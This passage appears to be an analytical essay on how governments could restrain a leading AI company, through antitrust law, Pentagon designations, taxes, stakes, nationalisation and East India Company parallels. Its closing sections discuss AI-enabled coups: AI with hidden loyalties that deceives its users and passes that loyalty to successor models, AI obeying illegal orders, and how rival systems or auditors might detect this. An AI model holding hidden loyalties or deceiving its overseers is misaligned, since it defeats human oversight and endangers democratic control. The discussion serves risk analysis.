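So far antitrust law seems helpful but weak, because it protects some of the leader's competitors and does the public little harm. The argument changes if competition itself is dangerous. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to slow down together so that safety research could catch up. He proposed that they agree on tests a model must pass before development continues, and perhaps on limits to computing power or to the use of AI in AI research. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law that would let them discuss some of this. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

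Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to make worse products than competition would have produced. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs said that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They did not object to any company slowing down by itself.

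Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without asking whether they did any good, and judge others by weighing benefits against harms. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement to slow development could fall into the first group because it limits what the companies produce. A promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company choosing its own timetable, would carry much less legal risk.

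The Supreme Court has rejected a safety argument of this kind. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend the ban on the grounds that competition was harmful. AI companies could answer that unsafe AI, unlike an unsafe building, could threaten everyone. But this is an argument for Congress to change the law, and a judge might feel bound by the existing law.

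Some lawyers think existing antitrust law allows AI firms to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that such agreements increase production and help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. His argument seems right for a narrow agreement, such as a shared test for whether an AI can escape its controls. It is harder to apply to a general limit on computing power, which would hold back safe products as well as dangerous ones.

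The subscribers may struggle to prove both that the companies made an agreement and that it harmed them. Four executives publicly supporting similar ideas may not amount to an agreement. On harm, Legal 500 reported that in 2026 another federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers might find it just as hard to prove that a better model would have appeared sooner without an agreement.

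Even a weak antitrust case can discourage a company that is unsure about joining a safety agreement, since successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers each paid $20 a month and a slowdown under the agreement made the service worth 10 per cent less for a year, their losses would be $1.2 billion and the damages $3.6 billion. The plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one of the companies.

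Antitrust law can also stop companies from agreeing to limit safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. By the same reasoning, AI companies could not legally agree to leave out an expensive safety feature that one of them was about to introduce. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has therefore argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Competition does reduce risk when customers want safer products and can recognise them, but customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

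### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Many critics suspected Amodei of trying to protect Anthropic's position. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would ruin new companies and help established ones.

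A voluntary slowdown alone would tend to have the opposite effect. Suppose the four leading companies agree to progress at half speed, and a developer four months behind them does not join. It gains half a month on them each month, so it catches up after eight months. The leaders would keep their advantage only if something also held back the companies outside the agreement, such as regulation or a shortage of chips. Ferguson was therefore right to worry mainly about the combination. Amodei did want regulation to cover companies that would not cooperate voluntarily, because a slowdown that leaves out the most reckless developer does not make anyone much safer.

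Such an agreement would make it harder for one company to pull away from the others, especially if it limited the use of AI in AI research. But the companies would also get used to making decisions together and learn a good deal about each other's plans. If their agreement later turned into a cartel, a small group could control the technology almost as firmly as a single company could.

It is unclear how much the companies need an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk to them. The US agencies said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, which is a good model for sharing warnings about dangerous AI behaviour. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements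 about the pace of development or the timing of releases, the kinds of agreement Amodei most wanted.

Companies also lack general guidance on cooperating with competitors. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The Justice Department has since considered new guidance, and Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, offered to meet any AI company with a concern. Companies can ask the department whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer makes a government lawsuit unlikely, but private plaintiffs can still sue, so only Congress can offer complete protection.

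### Exemptions and national champions

In 2026 Congress came close enough to granting an antitrust exemption that companies took the possibility seriously. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had earlier that year secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, at least for a time. By October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They do not seem to have got it. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection or whether existing law was enough.

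These proposals concerned cooperation between companies. A government that wanted one company to dominate, for example as a *national champion* against China, could help it a great deal without any new law. The Justice Department and the FTC could decline to sue, or settle for weak conditions. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president arrange agreements between competitors for national defence, and protects the companies from antitrust liability for carrying out those agreements.

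Presidents have put national security ahead of antitrust law before. In January 1953 Harry Truman ended a criminal investigation into the largest oil companies and replaced it with a civil case. The next year, the government encouraged five of these companies to join a consortium that would run Iran's oil industry, and the attorney general advised that the plan would not break antitrust law. The government protected the companies because it needed them to keep oil flowing to its allies.

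Officials sometimes reject the argument that a company is too important to national security to break up. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its case against AT&T because the armed forces relied on a single national telephone network. William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division, refused, and AT&T agreed to the break-up within a year. The government could be fairly confident that the telephones would still work afterwards. It might be less willing to break up an AI company if it believed that a few months' delay would let China take the lead.

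Even if the federal government protected a favoured AI firm, the states could still sue. In 2026, twelve states challenged Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department declined to, although they settled without making the company sell anything. California has also passed its own law against monopolisation, which takes effect in 2027. Congress could override the states, but only by a public vote.

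A US antitrust waiver would not bind the European Commission. The Commission could keep fining the company or restrict its business in Europe, but it would struggle to break up a company whose staff, data centres and models were in the United States. It could also threaten to shut the company out of the European market, which would matter as long as the company needed European customers more than they needed its AI.

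## What a government can do to a company with a large lead

A government that thought a company was becoming too powerful would not have to wait five years for an antitrust ruling. It could stop buying from the company, tax its profits, restrict its sales, give it orders or take it over. Some of these measures would cost shareholders a great deal of money but leave the company's controllers in charge, while others would do the opposite. For the United States, the differences are roughly these:

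| Measure | Likely trigger | Speed | What shareholders keep | What controllers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to buy | A dispute over terms or security | Days | Everything except government sales | Full control |
| Special tax | Very high profits | Months | Their shares, with lower profits | Full control |
| Release controls | A dangerous new capability | Days by pressure, months by law | Their shares, with delayed revenue | Control of everything but releases |
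| Export controls | Fear of helping a rival state | Days | Their shares and domestic sales | Control of everything but foreign sales |
| Compulsory orders | An urgent military need | Weeks | Their shares and payment for the work | Control of everything but which orders come first |
| Equity stake | A company that needs money or approval | Weeks or months | A smaller percentage | Depends on the rights the state gets |
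| Nationalisation | War or a severe crisis | Days to months | Compensation, if any | Nothing |

### Measures that stop short of taking control

When a government refuses to buy from a company, the harm depends on how much the company relies on government sales. A weapons maker might go bankrupt without military orders, but the leading AI companies sell mostly to businesses and consumers.

A special tax could take far more. By the end of the Second World War, the United States taxed company profits above a normal level at 95 per cent. Suppose an AI company made a profit of $1 trillion, of which $50 billion counted as normal. At that rate, it would pay $902.5 billion on the excess and keep $97.5 billion, before ordinary taxes. The founders would still decide what the AI did, though, and the tax would raise money only if Congress passed it and the company showed a profit. Since 2025, US law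 has let companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately, so a company that spent all its income on chips might owe very little.

The United States has no general licensing system for AI models, but officials can still influence what companies release. In mid-2026 the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Claude Fable 5 because it believed users could get around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the government gave no evidence or specifics, and that Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted officials to the problem, even though Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. It was unclear who had the legal authority to decide whether the model should be available.

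Export controls can take effect almost immediately. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. Four months later, the government agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Officials could restrict sales of AI in the same way. A leading company would lose its foreign customers, but the restrictions might protect its lead, because foreign competitors would find it harder to copy a model they could not use.

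### Compulsory orders and government stakes

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other customers' orders. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators for COVID-19 patients. Within two weeks the company signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, and it finished making them by the end of August. An executive who deliberately disobeys such an order can go to prison for up to a year.

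The act might not cover a company's best AI. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can generally reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A company that kept its best model for internal research could try to use this exception. A supplier can also reject an order if the government will not meet its usual terms of sale, and the company could argue that those terms include limits on how customers use its AI. The government could rewrite these rules, but the company might then challenge the changes in court.

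A government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 the United States took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. It agreed to take no board seat and to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier, it had received a *golden share* in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the business. That share pays no dividends but lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters. The government therefore got mainly cash-flow rights at Intel and only control rights at U.S. Steel.

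A golden share would do more to prevent private capture than a large financial stake. If the government owned 10 per cent of an AI company whose value rose from $1.3 trillion to $20 trillion, its stake would grow from $130 billion to $2 trillion. The government would then lose money by restraining the company. A golden share would let it block a dangerous decision without giving it a financial reason to allow it.

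### Nationalisation and the steel seizure case

A government can nationalise a company quickly if lawmakers agree. In February 2008 the British government announced that it would nationalise Northern Rock, a failing bank, and took ownership five days later under a new law. The shareholders received nothing, because an independent valuer decided that their shares would have been worthless without government support.

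Owners do better if the government takes over a healthy company temporarily. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the US railways in December 1917, during the First World War, and returned them in March 1920. Congress paid the owners a yearly rent based on the railways' average income over the three years to June 1917. The same formula would be much less generous to an AI company. If the company had earned $0, $10 billion and $50 billion in the three years before the takeover, its owners would receive $20 billion a year, even if its new AI could earn $1 trillion.

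A US president cannot seize a company merely because the country might need it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No law authorised this, and in 1947 Congress had decided against giving presidents such a power in labour disputes. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the seizure was illegal. Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress opposes it.

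The ruling limits presidents rather than Congress, which could authorise a takeover of an AI company if it paid compensation. Without such a law, the Defense Production Act would not be enough. It originally let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, and the companies got them back 55 days later, when the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unconstitutional. A court would find it much harder to undo the seizure of an AI company, because officials could copy the model before returning it. But the company's engineers might refuse to work for the government, which could leave officials with a model they could run but not improve.

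### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both a ban and a compulsory order. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

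That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call for permission whenever they needed an exception.

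On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon and others had up to six months to phase it out. Some agencies blocked Claude the same day. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

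Hegseth's boycott was much more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of the Pentagon's business. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. If they had followed the announcement literally, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power and the marketplaces that bring in about half of its revenue.

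The government did not defend such a broad boycott in court. It said military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary could sabotage a military system. But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

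Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

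The judges disagreed mainly over whether the Pentagon had to show that Anthropic meant harm. The majority said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would prevent Claude from doing work the military considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law covered a contractor that openly and honestly enforced its restrictions, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

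Henderson's view seems fairer to a supplier that states its terms before anyone signs. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat almost any software company as a security risk for limiting what its product will do. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

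*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. For now, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

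### How much power each side had

The government acted within three days of its ultimatum, and months passed before either court gave a final ruling. But the government did not get the terms it wanted, because Anthropic kept both prohibitions. Anthropic later completed the largest share sale in history, although it says the ban cost it billions of dollars in business. A ban on military use alone cannot stop a company with so many other customers.

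The government also needed Anthropic more than official statements suggested. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude was supporting US operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated the company a risk. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which is particularly good at finding software security flaws, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

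The dispute is weaker evidence of what would happen to a company with a decisive lead. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. If Anthropic's AI had been years ahead, a ban would have deprived the military of something it could not get elsewhere, and Hegseth would have had a much stronger reason to carry out his other threat to compel the company to cooperate. He never did, so no court has decided whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to remove an AI company's limits on how customers use its models.

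### What Washington has done since June 2026

An executive order in June created a voluntary process for companies to show the government their most capable models before release. The Cairo Review describes a 30-day period for testing under confidentiality rules, with no government approval required. But several executives reportedly thought that officials now expected early access. The process gives the government a better chance of noticing a large lead, but only if the company submits its best model.

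On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises, including internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check those controls, and outside audits. A company that broke these promises would lose some goodwill but probably face no legal penalty.

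Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Michael and the FTC's Andrew Ferguson, who have already confronted the AI companies. But Trump did not say what authority it would have, and he has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the beginning of February 2027.

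Stronger measures have not gone beyond discussion. In early June Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI developers, but the government does not seem to have acquired any by late November. The Cairo Review also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review expects Washington to leave the companies in private hands and gradually treat them more like defence contractors, which would be closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than to outright nationalisation.

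### How China dealt with Jack Ma

The Chinese government has shown how quickly a state can discipline a famous founder. Jack Ma co-founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled its financial affiliate, Ant Group. On 24 October 2020 he gave a speech in Shanghai accusing regulators of stifling innovation. Ant was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale to date. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start. He did not appear in public again until January 2021.

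Regulators opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba in December and fined it 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, less than four months later. They also made Ant restructure under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, reducing his share of the votes from more than 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. That July regulators fined Ant about $1 billion, and a share buyback valued it at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value at the time of the cancelled sale.

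The state never nationalised either company. It took away Ma's control but left him his shares, which were worth much less. Other investors also lost heavily, as Alibaba's share price fell by about 80 per cent in the two years after the speech, though a weak economy and stronger competitors also contributed to the fall.

Regulators had genuine concerns about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books. Banks supplied most of the rest of the money and carried most of the risk. Ant's reliance on banks also made it easy to control, because the state supervised the banks and owned many of them. A Chinese AI company that relied on the government for chips or electricity would be similarly easy to control.

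Beijing has reasons to be more careful with a leading AI company. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the company, and that the state already has enough influence without one. A state can also discipline a founder and still want the company to succeed. Ma returned to favour as China tried to revive private investment, and in February 2025 he attended a meeting of business leaders with President Xi Jinping.

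### Whether a government would act in time

A government's greatest advantage is that the company is on its territory. Police can enter a data centre, courts can freeze a bank account, and officials can have the power cut off. Better AI would not stop any of this unless it gave the company a way to resist. Officials would also have strong reasons to act. Segal warns that a company with superintelligence might use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. The US government imposed a sweeping ban on Anthropic over two contract terms, so it would probably not ignore a threat to its authority.

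In one of the scenarios in *AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) describe the US government and a few allies taking control of computing power, algorithms and talent because they fear a catastrophe. But they also explain that governments understand AI less well than the companies do, because governments make policy slowly and cannot match the salaries that companies pay scarce experts.

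A company might keep its lead secret for a while by using its better software only internally, but it could not easily hide the factories it would need to dominate the economy. In Davidson's nine-month scenario, the company would still have only 8 per cent as much capital as everyone else after five months. Long before then, officials would notice the construction sites, the power lines and the shortage of materials. Secrecy is a much bigger problem if the company could threaten the government with software alone.

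Officials could still take months to act. If they needed two months to recognise the lead, one to agree on a response and two to get a law through Congress, a company with a six-month lead would have only one month of it left. Emergency orders would be faster, and the government could defend them in court afterwards, as Truman did. The delay would matter most if officials disagreed about whether the company was dangerous, or liked what it was doing.

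A government might also depend on the company. Even with several suppliers available, the Pentagon allowed itself six months to stop using Claude. A military that relied on a single company's AI would have more to lose from a confrontation. It could protect itself by keeping a copy of the model on its own computers, as Claude's use on classified systems shows. But if the company's research was accelerating, the copy would soon be outdated, and the government would still need the company to cooperate to get new versions.

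Fear of China gives Washington good reason to keep the leading company running, but little reason to leave its founders in control. Officials could keep the engineers and data centres working while giving themselves a veto over the company's decisions or replacing its board. They would have to avoid driving away the staff, since a disorderly takeover might waste much of the lead they wanted to protect. The company's controllers are more vulnerable than its shareholders. The government might let investors keep their profits so that they continued to fund the work, but it would have much less reason to let a founder decide how to use the AI.

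## Whether a company or its leaders could escape the state

To keep a decisive lead, a company would have to stop its own government from taking that lead away. Its leaders could try to overpower the government or gain enough influence over it to be left alone. The strongest precedent is the English East India Company, which raised an army, collected taxes and ruled much of India. But it remained subject to Parliament, which began regulating its rule eight years after it gained the right to collect those taxes and eventually abolished the company.

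### A company that ruled India

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Around 1670 Charles II allowed it to acquire territory, mint money, command troops, and make war and peace. These powers were of little use against a strong state. In 1686 the Company went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. Its envoys had to prostrate themselves before the emperor and pay a large indemnity.

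The Company did much better once the empire began to break up after 1707. In 1757 Robert Clive and about 3,000 men defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, largely because the ruler's commander, Mir Jafar, had conspired with the Company. In 1765 the emperor gave the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which it could then use to buy Indian cloth and pay Indian soldiers.

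Much of the early wealth went to the Company's employees, who earned tiny salaries but traded for themselves and took bribes. According to Courtenay Ilbert's legal digest *Government of India*, a parliamentary committee counted nearly £6 million in gifts from Bengal's princes and other residents between 1757 and 1766. Investors bid the stock up to £284 by 1769, but war, a famine in Bengal and news of the Company's abuses helped bring it down to £122 by 1784.

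In 1773 the East India Company ran short of money and asked Parliament for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, capped its dividend at 6 per cent until it repaid the loan, and required it to show its accounts to the Treasury twice a year. The Regulating Act, passed the same year, named a governor-general and four councillors to run Bengal, and only the king could remove them during their first five years. In 1784 another act put the Company's directors under a Board of Control led by a minister.

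Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833, when it also made the Company close its commercial business. The Company went on governing India on the Crown's behalf. In the 1833 debate, the MP James Silk Buckingham called it "preposterous" to entrust an empire of a hundred million people to a joint-stock company, according to The Victorian Web. Parliament let the arrangement continue until the Company's Indian soldiers began a huge rebellion in 1857. In 1858, the *Government of India Act* transferred the Company's powers and revenues to Queen Victoria, and its army of about 240,000 men also went to the Crown.

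Ilbert concluded that a government soon has to take financial responsibility for a company that rules territory on a large scale, and then has to control it directly. The East India Company was regulated fairly soon, but the final takeover took much longer. After the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's revenue in 1765, Parliament took eight years to pass the Regulating Act, 19 to create the Board of Control and 93 to remove the Company from government altogether.

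### What the shareholders kept

The shareholders did better than the Company. In 1833 Parliament guaranteed them an annual dividend of 10.5 per cent on £6 million of stock. Indian taxpayers had to pay this £630,000 a year. The UK Parliament's *Government of India Act, 1833* denied the Company any other profit from its territories.

Parliament could end the dividend by paying £200 for every £100 of stock. Ilbert explains that the Company had to set aside £2 million to grow with interest to the £12 million needed to buy out the shareholders. The directors had asked for about £3 million. Reaching £12 million in 40 years required a return of about 4.6 per cent a year on £2 million, but only 3.5 per cent on £3 million.

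The dividend outlasted the Company's rule by 16 years. The Commons agreed in March 1873 to redeem it, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The UK Parliament's *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* stopped the payments on 30 April 1874, let the government offer shareholders other securities and provided for the Company's dissolution. An investor who held £100 of stock from 1834 to 1874 received about £420 in dividends and could then redeem the stock for £200.

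The shareholders had exchanged a risky claim on an empire for a safe, fixed income, a guaranteed dividend of 5.25 per cent of the redemption price. A similar bargain would protect investors in an AI company from losing everything but deprive them of most of the gains from a decisive lead. If the US government guaranteed Anthropic's owners the same rate on a value of $1.3 trillion, they would get about $68 billion a year, even if the AI went on to earn $1 trillion a year.

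### Distance, a charter and an army

The East India Company was hard to control partly because it was far away. Letters between London and Calcutta took about six months, so ministers could learn of a war long after it had begun. The leading AI companies have their headquarters and most of their staff within reach of the police. But very fast research could leave a government similarly far behind. If a company's AI did a year's worth of research every month, a government that took two months to respond would be reacting to technology two years out of date.

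The East India Company's charter gave it a legal monopoly and the right to wage war, but also made it depend on Parliament. From 1793 Parliament renewed the charter for 20 years at a time and used the renewals to take away privileges. AI companies have no such charter. They cannot lawfully raise an army, but lawmakers also have no fixed date on which they must decide whether the companies may continue.

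The East India Company's army fought Indian states and European rivals but never the British government. Its conquests show that a company can take over a weak or divided foreign state, especially with help from inside, but not that it can defeat its home state. An AI company has no army, so its leaders could seize power in a country like the United States only if AI gave them a substitute for soldiers.

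### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies and workers who keep the economy going. These people can refuse, and if too many do, the ruler loses power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace them.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where soldiers took power but later handed it back because people throughout society were so unhappy with military rule. The army could not run the country without the rest of society. He argued that with sufficiently advanced AI, a ruler might be able to replace the people who refused to cooperate.

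More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them. Soldiers in these countries are mostly loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so anyone who joined a plot would expect it to fail. An AI system would have this loyalty only if its developers built it in.

The Forethought report is about AI much more capable than today's, which could outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking, and could control robots that replaced soldiers. It identifies three ways such AI could make a coup easier:

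- **Loyalty to one leader.** AI systems that replace soldiers or officials might obey a single person, even when the orders are illegal.
- **Hidden loyalties.** An AI system might appear to serve its users while secretly serving someone else. If it helped to build later systems, it could pass on the same loyalty.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people might have AI so much better than everyone else's that nobody could anticipate or resist what they did with it.

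Heads of state, military officers and company leaders would have different advantages:

| | Head of state | Senior officers | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting advantage | Legal authority over soldiers and officials | Command of troops | Control of the best AI |
| Openly loyal AI | Could demand it as commander-in-chief | Could seek it for their own units | Could use it inside the company |
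| Hidden loyalties | Would need help from developers | Would need help from developers | Could order them, if staff did not object |
| Exclusive access | Would have to obtain it from the companies | Might have it through secret programmes | Have it by default |
| Main obstacles | Courts, lawmakers, voters and officials | Other units and civilian leaders | No lawful force of their own, and the risk of discovery |

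A president could publicly insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and might persuade a court that this was legal. A company's chief executive has no such authority and would have to act in secret. The exception would be a company that built an enormous industrial base for civilian purposes, as in Davidson's growth scenario, and could quickly convert it to making weapons, though it could not easily hide the factories.

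### What could stop a company's leaders

A company's exclusive access lasts only while its rivals are well behind. If two companies have similar AI, the government can use each one's system to check the other's for hidden loyalties. In the interview, Davidson suggested that one company's AI might operate a military robot while another's could switch it off. Even a small chance that the second system would detect a plot might deter the first company's leaders. The rapid turnover at the top of Epoch AI's rankings is therefore some protection, though that protection would disappear if one company's research began advancing much faster than its rivals'.

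Employees are a second obstacle. A chief executive who told hundreds of engineers about a coup could not expect all of them to keep quiet, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they had considerable power when they threatened to leave. The founders' control of shareholder votes would not help them much, because engineers don't need shareholders' approval to report a crime. Employees would be a weaker check if AI did most of the research, because fewer people would see what the company was building.

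Military systems would also be hard to subvert. Davidson expected armed forces to use hundreds of specialised AI systems, made by several contractors, rather than a single company's general-purpose model. Armed forces already look for sabotage by foreign spies, and the same checks might reveal sabotage by a company. He thought a company might be unable to keep control of so many interacting systems, even if its AI had helped design them.

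Plotters also could not be sure that a hidden loyalty would stay hidden. Somebody might keep a copy of the model and test it five years later with better methods. The company's own staff might find something suspicious in its records of how it trained the model. Davidson suspected that during most of a rapid advance in AI, the company would conclude from its own analysis that it might get caught. But outside auditors would be less likely to find anything if they had much weaker AI than the company or could not see its training data.

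The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the plotters would also have reason to distrust their own AI, because a system that can deceive everyone else on their behalf might be deceiving them too. If they thought there was a 5 per cent chance of this, they would be risking their comfortable lives, and perhaps everyone else's, on a plot that could end with the AI in charge. Davidson replied that a company might have much better tests than outsiders, and that many companies would probably deploy their AI widely despite such doubts. He agreed that leaders who took the danger seriously would be more hesitant.

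Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps with a chance of about 40 per cent each, which would make 16 per cent. He then thought the total should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the president. Two independent routes of 16 per cent each would give about 29 per cent. The estimate is too rough to be of much use, and it does not separate out the risk from companies. That risk is probably the smaller share, because a company's leaders would need secrecy for longer and have no legal authority over the armed forces.

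### Influence without force

A company might avoid all these obstacles by working through the political system. The East India Company won better terms this way, though it did not escape regulation. In 1783 it campaigned against a bill that would have handed its management to commissioners named by Parliament. George III also opposed the bill, and he dismissed the government after the House of Lords rejected it. The next government put the Company under the Board of Control but left it more independence than the bill would have.

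In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) describe several ways AI companies can weaken a government's control over them. Companies can lobby for favourable rules, threaten to move abroad, develop technology faster than officials can regulate it, or make the economy depend on them. But companies also strengthen states by improving public services and supplying the armed forces, and states help companies with subsidies and protection from antitrust law. Because both sides benefit, a government might give a company more and more power.

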